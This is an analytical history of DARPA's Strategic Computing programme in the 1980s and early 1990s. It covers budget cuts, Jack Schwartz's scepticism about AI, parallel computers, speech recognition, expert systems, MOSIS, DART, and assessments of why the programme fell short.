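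| Parallel computing, fiscal 1986, $ million | Budget in January | Budget in July |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prototype machines and components | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| General software and development tools | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Performance modelling and algorithms | 10.7 | 1.7 |

Squires dropped defence contractors' projects first, then the weaker commercial and academic ones. He also obtained $15.2 million for fiscal 1987 from the missile-defence office in return for advice on its computers. Even so, the cuts delayed the next generation of machines. DARPA bought far fewer prototypes for programmers to work with, and some military applications never received the expected parallel computers.

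### Schwartz's case against a crash programme

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University, succeeded Amarel in September 1987. He had worked on parallel computers and advised DARPA on Strategic Computing. He did not want the job but took it out of regard for Craig Fields, who was effectively running the agency between directors.

Schwartz had set out his view of AI in an encyclopedia article that year. He wrote that the field had yet to demonstrate "any unifying principles of self organization", by which he meant general rules from which a machine could develop its own competence in many subjects. He argued that expert systems worked because programmers had narrowed the problem and written clever code for it. If so, a programmer could learn little from a successful program for diagnosing infections about how to write one for managing ships, and DARPA had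 no theory on which to base a general-purpose tool. Amarel had reached a similar conclusion about such tools, but he responded by building specialised systems, while Schwartz doubted that the field deserved so much money.

Schwartz thought AI was possible in principle, but he believed that computers were still too slow for it and that existing methods worked on small problems but broke down on large ones. He said more spending would not supply the missing ideas: "If you don't have the idea, you can't create it by a crash program." He compared the attempt to rowing to the moon, which would fail however many rowers there were.

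Schwartz also thought that DARPA overestimated its influence. A senior IBM official had told him that the company needed to spend $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. Schwartz distinguished between swimmers, who choose a destination and struggle towards it against the current, and surfers, who wait for a wave and ride it. He thought DARPA was swimming towards machine intelligence, and he wanted it to look for fields that were already moving fast, where a modest sum might make a difference.

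This advice is good only if someone does the early work that leads to rapid progress in a field, and officials can tell which fields are about to advance. DARPA stopped funding speech recognition in 1976 because progress seemed too slow. Within three years, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT concluded that speech sounds were much easier to analyse than anyone had thought, and by 1987 speech was one of the most promising parts of Strategic Computing.

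The later history of expert systems supports Schwartz's judgement of them. *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, notes that the faster computers arrived as planned but expert systems still did not scale up. The number of combinations a program had to consider grew too quickly, and nobody found a practical way to write down everything a human expert knows. The essay therefore defends the surfer's approach, arguing that an agency as small as DARPA generally cannot make a technology work before its time.

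### What Schwartz cut and what he favoured

Schwartz toured the laboratories and made researchers justify their grants. On the West Coast, he sat at one end of a large hotel dining hall while each project leader stood alone at the other end and had 15 minutes or less to speak. Richard Fikes, who led the expert-system work at the software company IntelliCorp, called it "Kafkaesque" and thought Schwartz had come to kill the projects. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy led a half-hour presentation with measurements of three years' progress in speech, language and autonomous driving. Schwartz replied that he saw no improvement because he "didn't see any new ideas".

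The researchers had met many of the targets DARPA had set, but Schwartz judged their work by whether it had changed anyone's understanding of intelligence. This was hard on people who had signed contracts to meet those targets. Even so, Edward Feigenbaum, who specialised in the part of AI that Schwartz liked least, thought Schwartz had been fair.

ISTO budgeted $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987, counting both Strategic Computing and the office's ordinary research. By 1989 this had fallen by about a third, to less than $31 million. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz let the two companies developing general-purpose shells, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, finish their current contracts with reduced funding but refused to renew them. He also ended the land vehicle project.

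Schwartz increased the budget for speech recognition, partly because its researchers were developing standard tests of progress, and gave more money to Navlab, partly out of respect for Takeo Kanade. He spared the army's battle management system, which the army liked and would soon take over. He also started new work on machine learning and neural networks. His support for neural networks looks better now than it did then, because they have since replaced the speech-recognition methods of the 1980s.

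Robert Simpson and Allen Sears, who managed DARPA's AI research, tried to resist the cuts. In November 1987 they called Reddy, then president of the main American AI society, for help answering questions from DARPA's leaders about what the field had achieved and how to measure its progress. Simpson compiled a list of more than 80 AI systems in use or at the prototype stage. He said he could fund AI research for a decade for the price of one bomber. Schwartz was unmoved, but Simpson persuaded Fields, who had earlier pressed for deeper cuts, to restore much of the money for basic AI research in 1991.

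### Did Schwartz end the programme's AI work?

The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates the second major period of reduced funding for AI to 1987–93. Schwartz is easy to blame for it because he arrived at DARPA in its first year. DARPA's decisions did affect the whole field. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the agency provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

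But the commercial AI market was already weakening because of two problems that Schwartz did not cause. Cheaper, more powerful workstations were replacing expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language, and firms that sold expert systems were taking longer to deliver products than their investors had expected.

The worst cuts to Strategic Computing as a whole came in 1986, before Schwartz arrived, and the programme's total budget was at or near its highest in 1988, his first full year. But the earlier cuts had fallen mainly on parallel computers. The AI budget held up under Amarel and fell by about a third under Schwartz. He also changed the direction of the programme's AI research, but he kept much of it running. After he left in September 1989, his successor, Barry Boehm, restored the money Schwartz had cut. Boehm had himself been sceptical of AI until leading researchers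 persuaded him that the field's survival depended on DARPA.

### Strategic Computing 2

By 1988 Congress wanted to see results. DARPA also had instructions to produce prototypes that the armed services could use, as a presidential commission on defence management had recommended in 1986. Soon after the Pilot's Associate performed well in March 1988, DARPA ordered the air force to turn it into a low-risk product for an existing aircraft, using available computers. Carl Lizza of the air force complained that the project had lost the freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail".

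Fields became DARPA's director in May 1989. He worried that Congress would think the agency was "being paid twice" for Strategic Computing and for its ordinary AI research, and he made Schwartz appoint Squires as director of the programme. Squires was supposed to write an annual report that spring, but he instead produced a plan for a second phase, Strategic Computing 2, which would have run from 1990 to 1995.

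The new plan set out a procedure for joining the parts of the programme together, which the 1983 plan had lacked. Each project had to produce something that another project or an outside customer would use. For example, a chip designer might supply a computer builder, who would supply a programmer working for the navy. DARPA would give small sums to many new ideas and larger sums only to those that proved successful. The plan also added computer networks to the programme and put more emphasis on technology with civilian uses. The programme's pyramid diagram no longer showed machine intelligence separately but included it under "software".

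DARPA never released the plan. It published no annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988, and when Fields testified on the agency's budget in March 1990, he did not mention the programme by name. The work continued, although the programme's yearly funding had fallen below $100 million. Congress never received a formal account of how the promises made in 1983 had turned out.

### From machine intelligence to "grand challenges"

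In October 1987, a month after Schwartz arrived, Squires proposed a new five-year effort to build a computer capable of a trillion operations a second. A parallel machine's top speed is roughly the number of its processors multiplied by the speed of each. It could therefore reach a trillion with a million processors each performing a million operations a second, or with a thousand each performing a billion. Squires thought the second design was less risky. By September 1988 he wanted more than $1.1 billion over seven years, which was more than Strategic Computing spent in its entire history.

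Schwartz supported him because parallel computing was the emerging technology he had been looking for. The new machines were also better suited to science than to AI. A weather forecasting program, for instance, can divide the atmosphere into cells and give each processor a group of them, so all the processors can work at once. An expert system is harder to divide because one rule often depends on the conclusion of another.

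Other government agencies also wanted faster computers. A White House report of November 1987, for which Squires was executive secretary, proposed spending an extra $1.74 billion on high-performance computing over five years. The plan resembled Strategic Computing in many ways, but it left out AI and gave much more attention to networks. It also replaced the three military applications with "grand challenges", scientific problems that needed enormous amounts of calculation. A second report in 1989 listed weather and climate prediction, drug design, superconductivity and nuclear fusion among them. The applications of 1983 were supposed to determine which computers DARPA built, whereas the grand challenges provided uses for computers that Squires already wanted to build.

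President George H. W. Bush's advisers disliked government choosing technologies for industry. In April 1990 the administration removed Fields as DARPA's director after he used agency money to support an American company that was seeking Japanese investors. Supporters in Congress, above all Senator Al Gore, kept the computing plan alive, and Gore's High Performance Computing Act became law on 9 December 1991. By then the administration had accepted the programme and requested $638 million for high-performance computing across the government in fiscal 1992, $149 million more than the year before.

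DARPA split ISTO in two in June 1991. Boehm took software and AI, and Squires took computer hardware. Strategic Computing ended gradually, although War on the Rocks, a defence publication, writes of its "eventual collapse". Its most successful part moved into a larger programme with a different purpose, and the rest continued with little publicity until the account closed on 30 June 1993.

DARPA dismissed Squires in August 1993, three months after the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the agency for "overemphasizing hardware" while the software for parallel machines remained primitive. The software problem was partly a result of the choice Squires had made in the budget crisis of 1986. The GAO also found that DARPA had made no major purchases from rivals of its two favoured suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines.

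## What the research produced and how it has been judged

DARPA's 1983 plan set targets for the technology base as well as for the three military applications. By 1993 researchers had comfortably met some of these targets and abandoned others.

| Field | Target in the 1983 plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, any speaker, by 1992 | Met by the end of the programme |
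| Natural language | An assistant that could discuss a plan with its user by 1990 | Beat its targets for vocabulary and error rate |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992 | Dropped in 1987 |
| Expert systems | 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second | No general-purpose tool on this scale |
| Multi-purpose parallel computers | About 1,000 processors | 65,536 very simple processors in 1985 |
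| Signal-processing computers | A trillion operations a second by 1992 | Missed |

### Speech, language and vision

The speech researchers worked from the limited set of distinct sounds in English, which DARPA listed as 48, plus silence. They used a statistical technique called a hidden Markov model to estimate how likely each sound was to have produced a given stretch of a recording. This could not separate "right" from "write", so the programs also used counts of which words tend to follow which. After "turn", for example, "right" is much more likely than "write". For a recording *A*, the programs looked for the sequence of words *W* with the highest value of P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*), which is the chance that those words would sound like the recording multiplied by the chance that anyone would say them.

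Roland and Shiman report that speech recognition systems with the full 10,000-word vocabulary were running by the end of the programme and that companies were developing commercial versions. The objectives listed in the plan covered vocabulary, noise and stress but set no error rate, so a system could meet them and still make many mistakes. Even so, the speech researchers had started with a 1986 target of 100 words from one known speaker.

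Computer vision was the program's biggest disappointment. In the early 1980s a university robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor, and DARPA expected much faster computers to remove the delay. Computers got faster, but Roland and Shiman found that vision benefited less than any other part of AI. The computers could take in images, but researchers had no methods for interpreting them as quickly and accurately as people do.

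### The general-purpose expert system

A general-purpose tool mattered because writing rules was slow. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, took 20 person-years to reach 475 rules. At that rate, the 30,000 rules in DARPA's plan would have taken about 1,260 person-years, and programmers would have had to start again for each new subject.

DARPA gave the job to two small California companies, both connected with Edward Feigenbaum. IntelliCorp had begun by selling access to a program that advised biologists on cloning genes. In 1984 it received $1.3 million to extend its existing tool, KEE. The new version was to compare hypothetical situations, make plans, explain its conclusions and help experts enter their own knowledge. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities before, but nobody had combined them in one program. Teknowledge began with a two-year budget of $1.8 million and proposed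 a system called ABE, which would let separate expert systems and ordinary programs work together.

Neither Teknowledge nor IntelliCorp succeeded. Teknowledge finished ABE late, and it did less than the company had promised and did not sell. Teknowledge had written it in LISP, but General Motors, a major investor in the company, wanted its expert systems in C, which was more widely used. At IntelliCorp, Richard Fikes left in October 1987 for more stable funding at Stanford. The remaining researchers each worked on their own part of the tool, and nobody made the parts fit together.

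Some of the work was useful. Contractors on the military applications used KEE and ABE, and Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, said ABE had helped to model the Pilot's Associate and build a prototype planning system for the Pacific Fleet. But the applications still depended on software written separately for each task. Hayes-Roth concluded in 1993 that the expert systems of the day "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

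### Parallel computers

Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel computers, had studied an earlier DARPA machine, ILLIAC IV. Its price had risen from $8 million to $31 million, and it ran at about a twentieth of the promised speed. Nearly every component was new, so one late or faulty part could upset the whole design. Squires wanted each project to rely on as little untried technology as possible, and by mid-1986 he had spread the risk over 23 projects.

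The best-known computer was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis designed as a graduate student at MIT. A conventional computer moves data from its memory to a single processor, a piece at a time. Hillis gave each small block of memory its own simple processor and linked the processors in a network. An ordinary computer sent out an instruction, and all the processors carried it out at the same time, each on its own data. To smooth a picture, for example, each processor could hold one dot and average its brightness with that of the neighbouring dots.

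In 1984 DARPA offered Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, $3 million for a machine with 16,384 processors and another $1.65 million for one four times as large. Thinking Machines finished the first in May 1985, six weeks early, and the second by the end of the year. The company used slow, cheap chips that needed only air cooling.

The machines were harder to sell. Roland and Shiman give total sales as 150 in one place and 125 in another. DARPA bought at least 24, and commercial customers bought only about a tenth of the total. The machines were difficult to program, and many seem to have sat unused. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994, two years after its revenue peaked at $92 million. Hillis had wanted to build a machine that could think, but scientists also found the machines useful for problems such as fluid flow.

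Carnegie Mellon's Warp computer passed data along a row of processors, each of which did one step of the work. General Electric built a commercial version under a $2.6 million contract. Intel then helped the university fit each processor and its memory on a single chip, and the navy received the first two machines built with these chips, with 64 processors each, in 1990.

Squires did not always follow his own rule. He backed Bolt, Beranek and Newman's Monarch, a much more ambitious machine that needed new processors, switches and memory controllers. It ran over budget, and the company abandoned it in 1989. The National Security Agency had even less success with Project THOTH, an attempt to build a single computer 1,000 times as powerful as a Cray, the leading supercomputer of the time. The agency decided what it wanted before finding out what was possible, and cancelled the project in 1988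 without building anything. Squires's approach worked well by comparison, because DARPA still had Warp and the Connection Machine after Monarch failed.

### Chips by e-mail and obsolete computers

In the early 1980s a chip factory could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, could cost tens of thousands. DARPA's chip-making service, MOSIS, let researchers share the expense. Researchers sent their designs over a computer network to the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California. ISI combined many designs on one wafer, paid a commercial factory to make it, and mailed the chips back in about two months. In 1989 a small chip cost about $258.

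ISI allowed for faults by making several copies of each design. If each copy had a 40 per cent chance of being defective, the chance that at least one of three would work was 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. Designers followed rules that Lynn Conway had written with Carver Mead of Caltech. The rules expressed every dimension as a multiple of one unit, so factories could make the same design smaller as their equipment improved.

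MOSIS handled 258 projects in 1981 and 1,790 in 1985. The number fell during the budget cuts and a worldwide slump in demand for chips, then reached a record 1,880 in 1989. Roland and Shiman have little doubt that the service paid for itself. Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit, because MOSIS opened two years before the programme began. By then it had helped researchers at Stanford and Berkeley develop designs that led to Silicon Graphics' graphics computers and Sun's workstations.

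DARPA was less fortunate when it bought computers outright. From 1984 it supplied AI researchers with about 100 machines built to run LISP. These normally cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, but ISI negotiated discounts of 35 to 45 per cent. By early 1986 researchers were asking instead for general-purpose workstations, which could also run LISP and cost about a third or a quarter of the discounted price.

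Roland and Shiman say that DARPA followed the researchers "blindly down a dead end". The Good Science Project is more forgiving, arguing that an agency that makes risky bets has to accept some losses, and that the purchases got people working quickly and helped establish a common version of LISP. It adds that MOSIS carried less risk because it rented time in other people's factories. This defence is reasonable up to a point, but DARPA was itself paying for rapid improvements in chips and computers, so it had better reason than most buyers to expect a specialised machine to go out of date.

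### Did DART repay DARPA's spending on AI?

The largest financial claim for the programme concerns DART, software that helped military staff plan the movement of troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Roland and Shiman say that DART saved the Pentagon more than the whole of Strategic Computing had cost, according to *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern Branwen's review of their book. A 2002 article by Sara Hedberg attributes a larger claim to Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war, who said that DART had repaid 30 years of the agency's investment in AI within a few months.

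Reis was well placed to know what DART had done, but he was also describing his own agency's success. Testing his claim requires knowing what the same deployment would have cost with the old planning methods, which can only be estimated. Branwen adds that such a saving might reflect the cost of war, or how badly the Pentagon had planned its logistics, as much as it reflects AI.

It is also hard to say how much of DART belongs to Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman count it among the programme's applications, but it was not one of the three that DARPA promised in 1983, and after 1985 Saul Amarel had mixed the programme's projects with the rest of DARPA's computing research. DART is good evidence that AI planning software could be useful, but weak evidence that Strategic Computing paid for itself.

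### Roland and Shiman's history

Most of what is known about the programme comes from a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Keith Uncapher, the founder of ISI, approached Alex Roland, a historian at Duke University, about writing it in March 1992. Squires wanted Roland and fellow historian Philip Shiman to rely mainly on interviews with Squires and his colleagues and to tell the story as the interviewees saw it, but the historians insisted on other evidence. DARPA's contractors also wanted the right to accept or reject the manuscript, and the two sides argued for months over the terms.

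In 1995 Howard Frank, the new head of DARPA's computing office, decided to cancel the contract for the book. He reasoned that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies could use a critical one. He relented, then changed his mind again. Roland and Duke covered the shortfall, and MIT Press published *Strategic Computing* in 2002.

DARPA did not show the historians many of the files they asked for, though it never formally refused them access. They saw only one sample of e-mail, and their requests for more usually met with laughter. They found better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees. Branwen notes that when they asked people from the programme to name one document that could be taken at face value, nobody could.

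The book is therefore independent of DARPA, but it relies heavily on the memories and private papers of people with reputations to protect. Roland also became a good friend of Clinton Kelly, who had run the land vehicle project, and renewed an old friendship with Allen Sears, who had managed the expert-system contracts. Uncapher, who remained a firm supporter of the book, had founded the institute that ran MOSIS, one of the projects the book praises most. These ties don't make the account wrong, and it is often critical of the work that Kelly and Sears managed. There is also little to check it against. Economists who studied DARPA in 2018 called the book a notable exception to the general lack of research based on the agency's internal records.

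### "For want of connection"

Roland and Shiman put the programme's total cost at $1,000,417,775.68 and conclude that it "failed for want of connection". They use "connection" in three senses. The components had to work together, so that an expert system would run on a parallel computer and use the output of a vision program. The researchers who made the components also had to work together, and both had to be connected to users, who would say what they needed and adopt the results.

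DARPA did best at bringing researchers together. Sears held meetings about every six months at which people working on speech, vision and expert systems reported to one another, and he learned a good deal from how the others reacted. Connecting the components was much harder. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to find a way to manage the programme, none of which lasted. Ronald Ohlander wanted one contractor in each field of AI to combine that field's results and deliver them to the applications, but he left before the scheme was fully developed, and his successors did not pursue it consistently. Some researchers waited for components that never came, and others finished work for applications that DARPA had cancelled.

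Some projects had closer ties to users than others. The Pacific Fleet's staff helped shape their system and used it, whereas Thinking Machines never found enough customers. Strategic Computing also left out networks until the late 1980s, although Robert Kahn had made his name in networking. Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's network research, already had enough money and feared that the new programme would attract unwelcome attention from Congress.

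Roland and Shiman nonetheless credit the programme with several successes, including its support for research equipment and training, its work on speech recognition and, above all, its proof that computers with thousands of processors could do useful work. They add that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, though many companies and other programmes contributed to that. They think DARPA should have developed a broad range of technology and left others to combine it, an approach close to what Kahn had originally wanted.

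### Money, planning or timing?

Lost funding is the explanation that reflects best on the people who ran the programme, but it does not account well for the land vehicle's problems. The vehicle was already behaving erratically in November 1985, before the 1986 cuts took effect. The 1985 funding shortfall came mostly from the transfer of gallium arsenide research, which had no bearing on the vehicle's ability to find the edge of a road. The explanation has more support elsewhere in the programme. Amarel had little time or money left for combining the research after the 1986 cuts, and IntelliCorp lost its chief researcher because of uncertain funding.

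The way DARPA distributed the cuts is an even stronger objection to blaming them for the programme's failures. Parallel computing lost about half its budget between early 1986 and 1987, yet it became the programme's most visible success. Vision and general-purpose expert systems fell short even though the AI budget hardly changed in those years.

Roland and Shiman put more weight on the contradictory plan and constant management changes. DARPA had seven directors during the programme, including one acting director. These problems explain a good deal of waste, including the land vehicle's rushed demonstrations. They don't explain why Carnegie Mellon's researchers, who had no such deadlines, also couldn't write a single vision program that worked on every road. Better management could have delivered their software to Denver sooner, but nobody yet knew how to write such a program.

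Branwen argues that the technology was not ready and that the managers made little difference. His evidence is what happened later. Amarel had said there was no single method for solving every problem, but neural networks now come close to one, since the same kind of network can pick out objects in a picture or translate a sentence. These networks needed computers thousands of times faster than those of the 1980s and thousands of times more data. Branwen also points out that Roland and Shiman, who set out to write about people and politics, end by describing a story that "appears to be one driven by the technology".

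His explanation fits the pattern of success and failure best, because speech and parallel computing advanced while vision and expert systems fell short under the same managers and the same contradictory plan. It is less useful as a guide to running a research agency, because it is much easier to judge in hindsight whether a technology was ready, as DARPA's mistake over speech recognition in 1976 had shown.

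### When the promised abilities arrived

Speech recognition reached the public before self-driving vehicles did. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program for personal computers that went on sale in 1997, used the same kind of statistics as DARPA's researchers. DARPA held a race for self-driving vehicles across the Mojave Desert in 2004, but none finished. Five finished another race in 2005. Branwen traces today's driverless taxis to those races and thinks the mixed results of the 1980s vehicles may have encouraged DARPA to hold them. Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying passengers in Arizona by 2018 and by 2025 was selling rides without a human driver in several American cities.

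AI in combat aircraft now does more than advise the pilot, which was the role DARPA proposed for it in 1983. In September 2023 an AI program flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, with safety pilots on board in case the program made a mistake. Two prototype uncrewed jets made their first flights in 2025, and the air force wants to send such jets into combat alongside its fighters.
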